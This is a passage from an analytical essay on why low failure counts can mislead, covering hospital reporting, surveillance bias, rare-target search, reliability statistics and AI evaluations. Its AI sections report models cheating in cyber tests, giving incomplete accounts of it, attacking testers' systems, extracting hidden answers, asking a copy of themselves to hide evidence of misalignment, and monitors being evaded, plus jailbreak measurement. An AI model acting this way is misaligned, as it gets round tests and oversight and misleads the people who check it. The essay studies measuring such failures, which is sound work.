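### Contractors that aim for zero

A target of zero injuries is the strictest threshold, since a single reported injury breaks it. Many large British construction companies adopted such targets. In *UK construction safety*, Sherratt and Dainty (2017) analysed four years of data from the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, and found that workers on sites with a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury. They called this a possible "zero paradox" and advised caution.

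Neucom, an accident-investigation firm that defends zero targets, gives the figures in a critique, *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020). The study covered 20 of the largest contractors, nine with a zero policy and 11 without. The nine had four deaths and 214 major injuries, while the other 11 had no deaths and 135 major injuries. Adjusted for the amount of work, the rates were about 7 deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover with a zero policy and about 6 without one.

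That is a small difference. If injuries happen independently, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The zero group also did more of the work, roughly 58% measured by turnover, so four random deaths would all fall in that group about one time in nine.

Turnover is also a poor measure of exposure. A contractor that installs expensive equipment can earn £1 billion with fewer hours of labour than one that digs tunnels, and its workers face different hazards. Companies might also have adopted zero policies because they took on riskier projects or had bad records. If a zero policy discourages reports, injuries are undercounted most at the companies that have one, and the true gap would be wider than the recorded one. British employers must legally report serious injuries, but non-fatal injuries are still substantially under-reported, especially among the self-employed.

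Neucom's main objection is that Sherratt and Dainty sorted the companies by reading their websites. A promise on a website is weak evidence of what happens on a building site. Neucom believes that three of the four deaths occurred at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, and that its sites did not practise the zero policy its board had signed up to. Moving that company to the group without a zero policy would leave one death in the zero-policy group and three in the other.

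The study named no companies, so this identification is an inference. The proposed correction is also flawed, because if a critic can decide after a death that the company never truly followed the policy, no number of deaths will count against the policy. For a fair test, researchers would have to inspect sites and sort them by whether they follow the policy before looking at the accidents. Until someone does that, the data do not show that zero policies cause serious accidents, nor do they suggest that workers under such policies are safer.

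Some companies have since narrowed the goal from zero recordable injuries to zero deaths and serious injuries. People have fewer opportunities to reclassify a death than a cut finger, and several of the companies that Oguz Erkal and colleagues surveyed said the narrower goal worked better.

### A cluster just under eight minutes

Reclassifying an injury leaves no trace in the yearly total. Changes to a measurement can be easier to spot if the individual values are kept, as English ambulance records showed. The government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood's 2006 study of targets in English health care found that some services' response times bunched just under the eight-minute mark.

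If response times are recorded accurately, there should be many calls at six minutes, somewhat fewer at seven and fewer again at eight, with some random variation. The suspicious records instead had a spike just below eight minutes and unusually few calls just above. Health inspectors found signs that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times in this way.

A service can meet a target of reaching 75% of emergency calls within eight minutes by changing only a few records. Suppose it answers 1,000 calls, reaching 720 in time and another 60 in between eight and nine minutes. If someone shortens the recorded times for 30 of those 60 to eight minutes or less, the service meets its target with exactly 750, although no patient received help any sooner.

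Some bunching could come from real effort, for example if dispatchers give priority to crews that can still arrive in time. But that should shorten a range of response times and is unlikely to produce a sharp spike at one particular minute. It would also disadvantage patients whose ambulances have already missed the eight minutes, because any further delay no longer affects the figure.

### Silence on hospital wards

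People also keep failures to themselves when no target or bonus is at stake. The best-known evidence is Edmondson's study of eight nursing units in two teaching hospitals, which found more detected drug errors in better-led units. For six months, medical investigators working independently of Edmondson looked for drug errors in patients' charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff. The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per 1,000 patient days. These rates had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching.

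The relation became slightly stronger once Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, which counts against the explanation that better-led units received sicker patients. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. Edmondson notes this difference in support of her view that units differed in their willingness to report. If the well-led units had just made more errors, both correlations should have been high. With only eight units, however, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

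A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the error rates closely, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager had made her feel "on trial". These findings suggest that the teams with the most to fix may be the least likely to admit it. Edmondson could not separate the errors people made from the ones that became known.

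To separate them, someone has to look for harm without relying on what the hospital recorded, then check how much of it the hospital did record. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) checked whether hospitals had incident reports for harm events that investigators had already identified among patients discharged in October 2008. The reporting systems contained about 14% of the events. Staff had not thought another 61% were reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by another US health agency, staff had voluntarily reported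 none of the "never events", which are grave errors such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

All the hospitals had a reporting system, and their administrators relied heavily on it to identify problems. Hospital accreditors told HHS OIG that they don't examine how a hospital collects its reports unless their survey reveals a problem. An accreditor may therefore have no reason to investigate when a hospital's staff report very little.

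HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals gave information on 266 harm events. Of these, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and HHS OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals had definitely captured, which is less than the half that the report's title might suggest.

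Even 35% is well above 14%, but some of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the later study also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems, such as reviews of medical records. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of the office's work on patient harm, says only that hospitals may have become better at capturing events.

In the 2025 study, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Staff most often left an event out because they did not regard it as harm. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff saw the event as a known complication or side effect in 46% of the missed cases. Some hospitals required a report only after a serious injury or death. In a further 20% of missed cases, staff had found the harm difficult to distinguish from the patient's underlying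 illness, which is partly a failure to notice it.

Many failures go unrecorded without anyone being dishonest. A surgeon who knows that 2% of patients get an infection after a certain operation may regard each infection as bad luck and leave it unreported, even if better hygiene would have prevented it. The hospital's record then contains no infections from that operation, and nobody can see whether the rate has risen to 4%. A narrow definition of failure can also benefit a hospital that wants a good record, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the hospital keeps it out of habit or self-interest.

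Hospitals also reported few of the events they captured to anyone outside. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the authorities, and that they reported five of these. They also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 to outside bodies. In total, 12 of the 266 harm events, fewer than one in 20, led to a report outside the hospital. The numbers at this last step are small, but most of the gap exists because the rules covered so few events. Even if every hospital had obeyed them, outside bodies would have received reports of only 22 events.

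### Months without public AI incidents

Reports of AI incidents can also be published late, which makes a recent period look safer than it was. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside systems during tests as early as April. A June incident involving access to a Medicare portal became public in September. Google also confirmed a case from May that September. A search of the public record at the end of June would have found none of the three, although all had begun by then.

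The delay between an incident and its announcement includes the time taken to discover it and the time taken to disclose it afterwards. If a developer announces a breach three months late, its monitoring may have missed the breach until the day before, or it may have discovered the breach within a day and chosen to stay silent. To tell which happened, readers need the dates of the event, its discovery and its publication for each incident.

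Some silence is reasonable. The developer may first have to warn the affected organisation, close the security hole and work out what happened, and an early announcement could help other attackers. But the same weeks of silence also protect a product launch or a fundraising round. An outsider who knows only the length of the delay can't tell why the developer waited.

Delays in disclosure predictably make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a developer has exactly four incidents every month, and each becomes public three months later. At the end of December, a chart of known incidents by the month they happened shows four a month up to September and none after that, so the developer seems to have solved the problem in October. In a chart drawn at the end of March, the apparent improvement starts in January.

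If analysts know how long disclosures usually take, they can correct for the delay. For example, if half of all incidents become public within three months, they can double the count for a month that ended three months ago. The three cases from 2026 are a poor basis for such a correction because they are so few and because their delays are likely to be shorter than is typical. An incident from May 2026 that stays secret for two years cannot yet appear on anybody's list, and one that never becomes public has no delay to measure.

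### When people report a lot

A low incident count can mean that staff are not reporting, but a high count, even if it reflects openness, is not reliable evidence of safety either. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), Howell and colleagues studied English hospitals, which send their incident reports to a national system. Hospitals with higher reporting rates did not have significantly lower mortality or more satisfied patients, though they did face fewer legal claims per bed. Howell and colleagues concluded that reporting rates should not be used to compare the safety of hospitals.

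Reports may still contain useful information despite this result. A hospital's mortality depends heavily on how ill its patients are when they arrive, and most incident reports describe events that harmed nobody. Good leadership may also reduce errors while encouraging staff to report a larger share of them, so the reporting rate could rise, fall or stay the same.

If a hospital has 75 incidents per 1,000 patients and staff report 80% of them, it files 60 reports per 1,000 patients. A hospital with 300 incidents per 1,000 patients files the same number if staff report only 20%. A regulator who rewards high reporting rates would reward both equally. In contrast to Edmondson's findings, other research on hospital nurses found that units where staff had better habits for catching problems together went on to report fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months. So a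 unit with few reports may also have few failures.

Rewarding reports gives staff an incentive to file trivial ones. If a ward has to file 30 incident reports a month, its staff can meet the quota with late meals and missing pens. The total rises, and the people who read the reports have less time for the serious ones. The monthly total would be the same for a ward that reached 30 by becoming more open about drug errors.

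If the reports are genuine and contain no duplicates, a hospital with 60 reports per 1,000 patients had at least 60 incidents per 1,000 patients, but the count sets no upper limit.

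## Failures that the detector never sees

Even staff who report every failure they notice can't report the ones nobody notices. A smoke alarm with a flat battery stays silent during a fire, just as a working alarm does when there is no fire. The more reliably an alarm detects fires, the more its silence should reassure people.

### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose a developer believes that a new AI model either misbehaves in 1% of its runs, at random, or never misbehaves, and considers the two equally likely. The developer watches 300 runs with a monitor that never raises a false alarm, and the monitor flags nothing.

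A model that never misbehaves is certain to produce this result. A model that misbehaves can produce it too, if it happens to behave well in all 300 runs or if the monitor misses its failures. Call the share of runs with misbehaviour p, the monitor's sensitivity s and the number of runs n. Each run leads to a flag with probability ps, so the probability of no flags at all is

L = (1 − ps)ⁿ

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, then gives the probability that the model misbehaves. Starting from even odds, it is

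L / (1 + L)

| Monitor's sensitivity | Chance of no flags if the model misbehaves | Probability of misbehaviour after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 7% | 6% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% |
| 10% | 74% | 43% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model misbehaves, and that a misbehaving model fails about three times in 300 runs. If a monitor that catches 90% of failures flags nothing in 300 runs, the probability of misbehaviour falls to about 6%. With a monitor that catches 10%, it falls only to about 43%. The weaker monitor would catch an average of 0.3 failures from a misbehaving model, so it would probably flag nothing whether or not the model misbehaves.

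More runs can make up for a weak monitor, but only if the monitor has an independent chance of catching each failure. In that case, the developer would need about 2,700 clean runs with the 10% monitor to learn as much as from 300 with the 90% one. Suppose instead that there are ten equally likely kinds of misbehaviour, and a misbehaving model shows just one of them. The monitor always catches nine kinds and never catches the tenth, perhaps because it reads the model's messages but not the files it edits. Its sensitivity is still 90% on average, but after 300 clean runs the probability that the model misbehaves is about 13%, and more clean runs can't bring it below 9%.

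Developers may also not know how sensitive their monitor is. If it seems equally likely to catch 90% or 10% of cases, the probability of misbehaviour after 300 clean runs is 29%. This is higher than the 18% for a monitor known to catch half of all cases, even though the average sensitivity is the same.

Sensitivity can also drop to zero because the alerts are switched off. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) how one of its researchers played the part of a model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort.

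### Hospitals that look harder

In a hospital, the detector is often a scan, and doctors decide how often to use it. After major surgery, some patients develop blood clots in their veins, which can travel to the lungs and kill them. US hospitals publish their clot rates. A hospital that scans more readily than another will find more clots and appear to give worse care, a distortion known as *surveillance bias*.

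Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues looked for this bias in the records of 954,926 Medicare patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals (*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, 2013). They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and found 5.0 clots per 1,000, adjusted for patients' risk. The group that scanned most did 167 scans and found 13.5 clots, and the clot rate rose from each group to the next. If the true rate was the same everywhere, the hospitals that scanned least found at most 37% of their clots (5.0/13.5).

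The cause might also run the other way, since hospitals whose patients have more clots see more swollen legs and order more scans. But clots and scans should then rise roughly in proportion. Instead, scans rose about fivefold and clots less than threefold, so clots per 100 scans fell from about 16 to 8. That fits hospitals scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot. These ratios are rough because one patient can have several scans.

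Another finding of the 2013 study is hard to explain if the clot rate measures the quality of care. Hospitals with more features of high quality, such as size and accreditations, gave the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest (95.5% against 93.3%), yet their adjusted clot rate was higher (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Large hospitals may also treat sicker patients than the adjustment allows for. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates*, acknowledged that others had questioned the earlier results and set out to retest them with better clinical data. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* that several studies had found surveillance bias in the federal clot measure. The two later papers share authors with the 2013 study,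 so they are not fully independent support for it.

*The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12* cites a study in which scans before surgery found clots in 10% of high-risk cancer patients without symptoms. Some of these clots may never harm anyone, so a hospital that finds more of them hasn't necessarily prevented more harm. But the same paper notes that the federal measure is one of a set used to rank surgical programmes and impose financial penalties on hospitals. A hospital can improve its figure by scanning less, but some patients will then go home with untreated clots.

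Changes in scanning also distort comparisons over time within a single hospital, just as better detectors made the imaginary Site B look worse in the year it became safer. Provost (2026) argues in *Measurement and Quality Improvement* that hospitals need a stable and credible way to measure clots before they can tell whether a change in care has helped.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

Human inspectors can miss a larger share of failures because failures have become rare. To study tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in breast X-rays, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

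Although nobody was hurrying the volunteers, they decided much sooner that a picture contained no tools when tools were rare, so they stopped looking before they had searched it properly. This habit is sensible in most of life, where long searches for things that are almost never there waste time.

The habit also makes an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose better screening at check-in cuts the share of bags with a forbidden item from 50% to 1%, and the inspectors miss items at the same rates as the volunteers. They would find an item in 46.5% of bags before the change and in 0.7% afterwards. The real rate would fall by a factor of 50, but the recorded rate by a factor of 66.

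Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that the problem was easy to fix. They thought that people who rarely see a target get used to answering quickly, and that many misses are hasty responses they would take back if they could. That may be true for some tasks, but in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. Professionals have the same difficulty. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained airport screeners, as they reported in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

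The strongest evidence comes from a working hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of X-rays with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added X-ray. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study.

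In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In the laboratory, where half the X-rays showed cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

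The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues considered whether motivation could explain the result, but thought it should have had the opposite effect, since the radiologists believed the clinic's patients were real. They could not run the ideal experiment because everyone in a clinic would notice if half of its X-rays suddenly showed cancer, and a laboratory test with a realistic share of cancers would need thousands of normal X-rays.

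Whatever the cause, a hospital that had tested its radiologists only in the laboratory would have measured their sensitivity at 88%, when in daily work it was 70%. A test can therefore overstate how well a detector works if failures are far more common in the test than in daily use.

A detector with high average sensitivity may also miss most of the rarest failures. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Because most of the items to be found are common ones, the rare items missed would barely lower the overall detection rate.

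Researchers have had little success in reducing how often people miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his co-workers tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. For that remedy, the researchers interrupted the work with bursts of pictures that contained many targets and told the searchers how they had done.

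The people who check a program's results by hand may become careless as failures get rarer, even when the program judges each case separately and so isn't prone to the same problem.

### Cheating in British cyber tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), combines a program with human checks. The institute tests how well AI models can hack. In each task, a string of letters and numbers, called a flag, is hidden in a simulated computer environment, and the model has to get it by finding and exploiting weaknesses. The rules limit which systems the model may attack. AISI counted a model as cheating if it took a shortcut that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. Nobody had prompted the models to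 cheat.

AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the record of each run, including the tested model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
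|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI presents these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The text of the study doesn't give the missed share, so readers can't correct the rates for it. Even if it did, the figure would not account for attempts too subtle for both the monitor and people to catch, because the test used only cheating that people had found.

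Missed attempts can also distort the ranking. The monitor flagged cheating in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7.8% of Mythos Preview's, but if it caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts and only 50% of Mythos Preview's, both models tried to cheat in about 16% of runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the measured rates if the runs are independent. The order of the three OpenAI models means little, however, because with 475 runs, chance can move a rate by about three percentage points in either direction.

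Nobody has shown that the monitor's sensitivity differed that much. There is reason to think it differed somewhat, because the monitor had different material for each model. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes down and, according to The Decoder, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took the step anyway.

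AISI also asked the models what they had done. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did mention the action, they often described it as allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. A developer who relied on confessions would therefore miss many of the cases the monitor caught.

A second detector caught the most serious case. AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

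AISI also reads the records by hand for the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught. But a reviewer who had missed a successful cheat would say the same. The Decoder's figures show how often reviewers would have no written reasoning to read, and the research on breast X-rays gives some reason to doubt that people stay equally alert when most records are clean.

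### What an attack success rate measures

Developers also look for weaknesses by having a *red team* attack their systems before real attackers do. One common attack is a *jailbreak*, which tries to word or disguise a harmful request so that a model complies. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. A red team is a detector too, and if it is unskilled or gives up early, the rate will be low even for a system that is easy to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many defences with near-zero reported attack success failed against stronger attackers who adapted to them.

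Suppose each attempt to get a dangerous recipe out of a model has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding. A red team that tries once per request will report a success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the recipe.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it makes sense to compare two such rates only if they estimate comparable quantities and each rate estimates its quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to judging a new drug by the share of patients alive after two years and the old drug by the share alive after three.

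They found this mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the researchers had generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they had generated a single answer. A request that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two percentages.

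Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a version of Llama 2 without using a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times, with the randomness of the answers turned up, and counted a request as successful if any answer complied. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

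Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so counting answers to them as successful attacks overstates the danger. The earlier study had reported that more than 80% of attacks in its category of forbidden political activities succeeded against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

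Even with identical requests and the same number of attempts, the judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. The judge is usually another AI model. If α is the true share of harmful answers, s the judge's sensitivity and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected success rate is

sα + f(1 − α)

When f is zero, this is the true failure rate multiplied by the probability of noticing, as in the identity for recorded failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The counts for 100 answers from each system are as follows.

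| | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| System B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

System A appears safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. This can happen with real models. In one earlier study, judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made that error with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each type of attack.

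Their criticism applies to comparisons of rates. A single successful attack still proves that a weakness exists, however the red team counts its attempts. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, and its strength depends on who was attacking and for how long.

### When a cleaner record is more worrying

In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made it hard to tell how capable the model was. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR regarded neither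 figure as robust. Any cheating it missed would count as success and raise the first estimate.

METR called the misbehaviour of OpenAI's model a "reassuring sign" about the company's ability to catch worse. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had found incidents in its own use of the model and shared them. OpenAI had also avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. There was some evidence to support this worry, as the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment in incidents that OpenAI reported, and METR saw the model reason about the test environment.

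The reassurance is the weaker part of this argument, because catching obvious failures is little evidence of how many subtle ones go undetected. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

One objection to METR's reasoning is that no test could count in a model's favour, because a model that misbehaves is unsafe and one that doesn't may be hiding something. A developer would then have no reason to run a test.

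Some invented numbers show where the objection goes wrong. Suppose that, before a test, there is a 40% chance that a new model behaves well, a 40% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 20% chance that it misbehaves but hides it. The test always catches open misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm. It catches a model that hides its misbehaviour with probability s. After a clean result, the probability of hidden misbehaviour is

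0.2(1 − s) / (0.4 + 0.2(1 − s))

If s is 0, a clean result raises the probability of hidden misbehaviour from 20% to 33%, so METR's concern is justified. But the result is still good news overall, because it also raises the probability that the model behaves well from 40% to 67%. Whether people should be more worried depends on how much worse hidden misbehaviour is than open misbehaviour. If s is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability of hidden misbehaviour to about 5%. With these starting odds, a clean result leaves that probability unchanged when s is 50%.

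A clean result is therefore stronger evidence when the test is more sensitive, and someone has to measure that sensitivity separately, for instance by planting known failures. These should include well-hidden failures, because a monitor's record of catching clumsy cheats doesn't show how often it catches subtle ones. The objection still applies to anyone who distrusts every clean result but won't say how sensitive a test would have to be to change their mind.

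METR says outsiders cannot tell from an ordinary pre-release evaluation whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

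## What a low or zero failure count can prove

In the example of 300 clean runs, Bayes' rule gave an exact probability of misbehaviour only because the model had two possible failure rates, 1% and zero. In practice the rate could be almost anything, so it is more useful to ask how high it could be before a clean record became surprising.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent of each other. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains solves

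(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when a journal reports a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster of their own. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 2% remains quite possible, since it would produce no deaths in 100 operations 13% of the time.

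A few failures quickly raise the upper bound on the true failure rate. The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure in n runs, 6.3/n with two and 10.5/n with five. A developer who finds one failure in 300 runs has a recorded rate of 0.33%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

If the detector has a sensitivity of s, the rule limits ps instead of p, so the bound on the true rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

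| Clean runs | Upper bound if the detector finds every failure | Failures a day at a million uses | Upper bound if it finds half | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.02% | 200 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.0002% | 2 |

A developer with a perfect detector needs three million runs without a failure to be reasonably sure that a system used a million times a day fails no more than once a day. The runs also have to be a random sample of production. Sending the same harmless prompt 300 times tests only that prompt. If the developer changes the model after 200 of 300 runs, only the last 100 count as evidence about the new version, unless there is good reason to think the change could not have introduced new failures.

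The bound is a worst case, and treating it as the best estimate can mislead people. Suppose an old treatment has caused ten serious complications in 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.1%, and a new one has caused none in 300. A hospital that took the new treatment's bound of 1% as its rate would judge it ten times as dangerous as the old one and reject it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the risk instead.

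*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. For example, if harm occurs only when two independent safeguards both fail, and each has passed 300 tests, multiplying their bounds gives a combined bound of 1 in 10,000. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, there is less than a 1% chance that the true combined rate is that high.

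### Software that must almost never fail

For some systems, even three million clean runs would be far too few. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

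They asked what a tester can conclude from software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Let failures occur at an unknown constant rate λ, and treat every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ clean hours, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of another t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

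After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. To have a 50% chance of another billion clean hours, the software must already have run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take one computer about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the required failure rate would take three times as long.

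Running copies on a thousand computers at once would cut the time to 114 years. This works for failures that are equally likely in any hour, but a thousand one-hour tests would miss a fault that appears only after long use, such as a counter that overflows in its thousandth hour.

A tester who already has good reason to trust the software needs less evidence, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only 1,000. The tester essentially has to believe in those odds before testing begins.

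Littlewood and Strigini therefore looked for other evidence that could justify such confidence. One candidate is the record of the development method. If all n projects so far have succeeded, and the tester began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes it is 92%, leaving a one-in-12 chance that the next product falls short. A second is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions outvote one that fails. This improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. A third is mathematical proof, but proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini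 thought that combining these kinds of evidence would help, though not dramatically.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Almost 12 times as much testing raised the average less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

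Some software is extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this from long use of very many copies, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's argument concerns what anyone can know before a system enters service. Faster computers have not changed the arithmetic behind that argument. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

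### Hundreds of millions of miles

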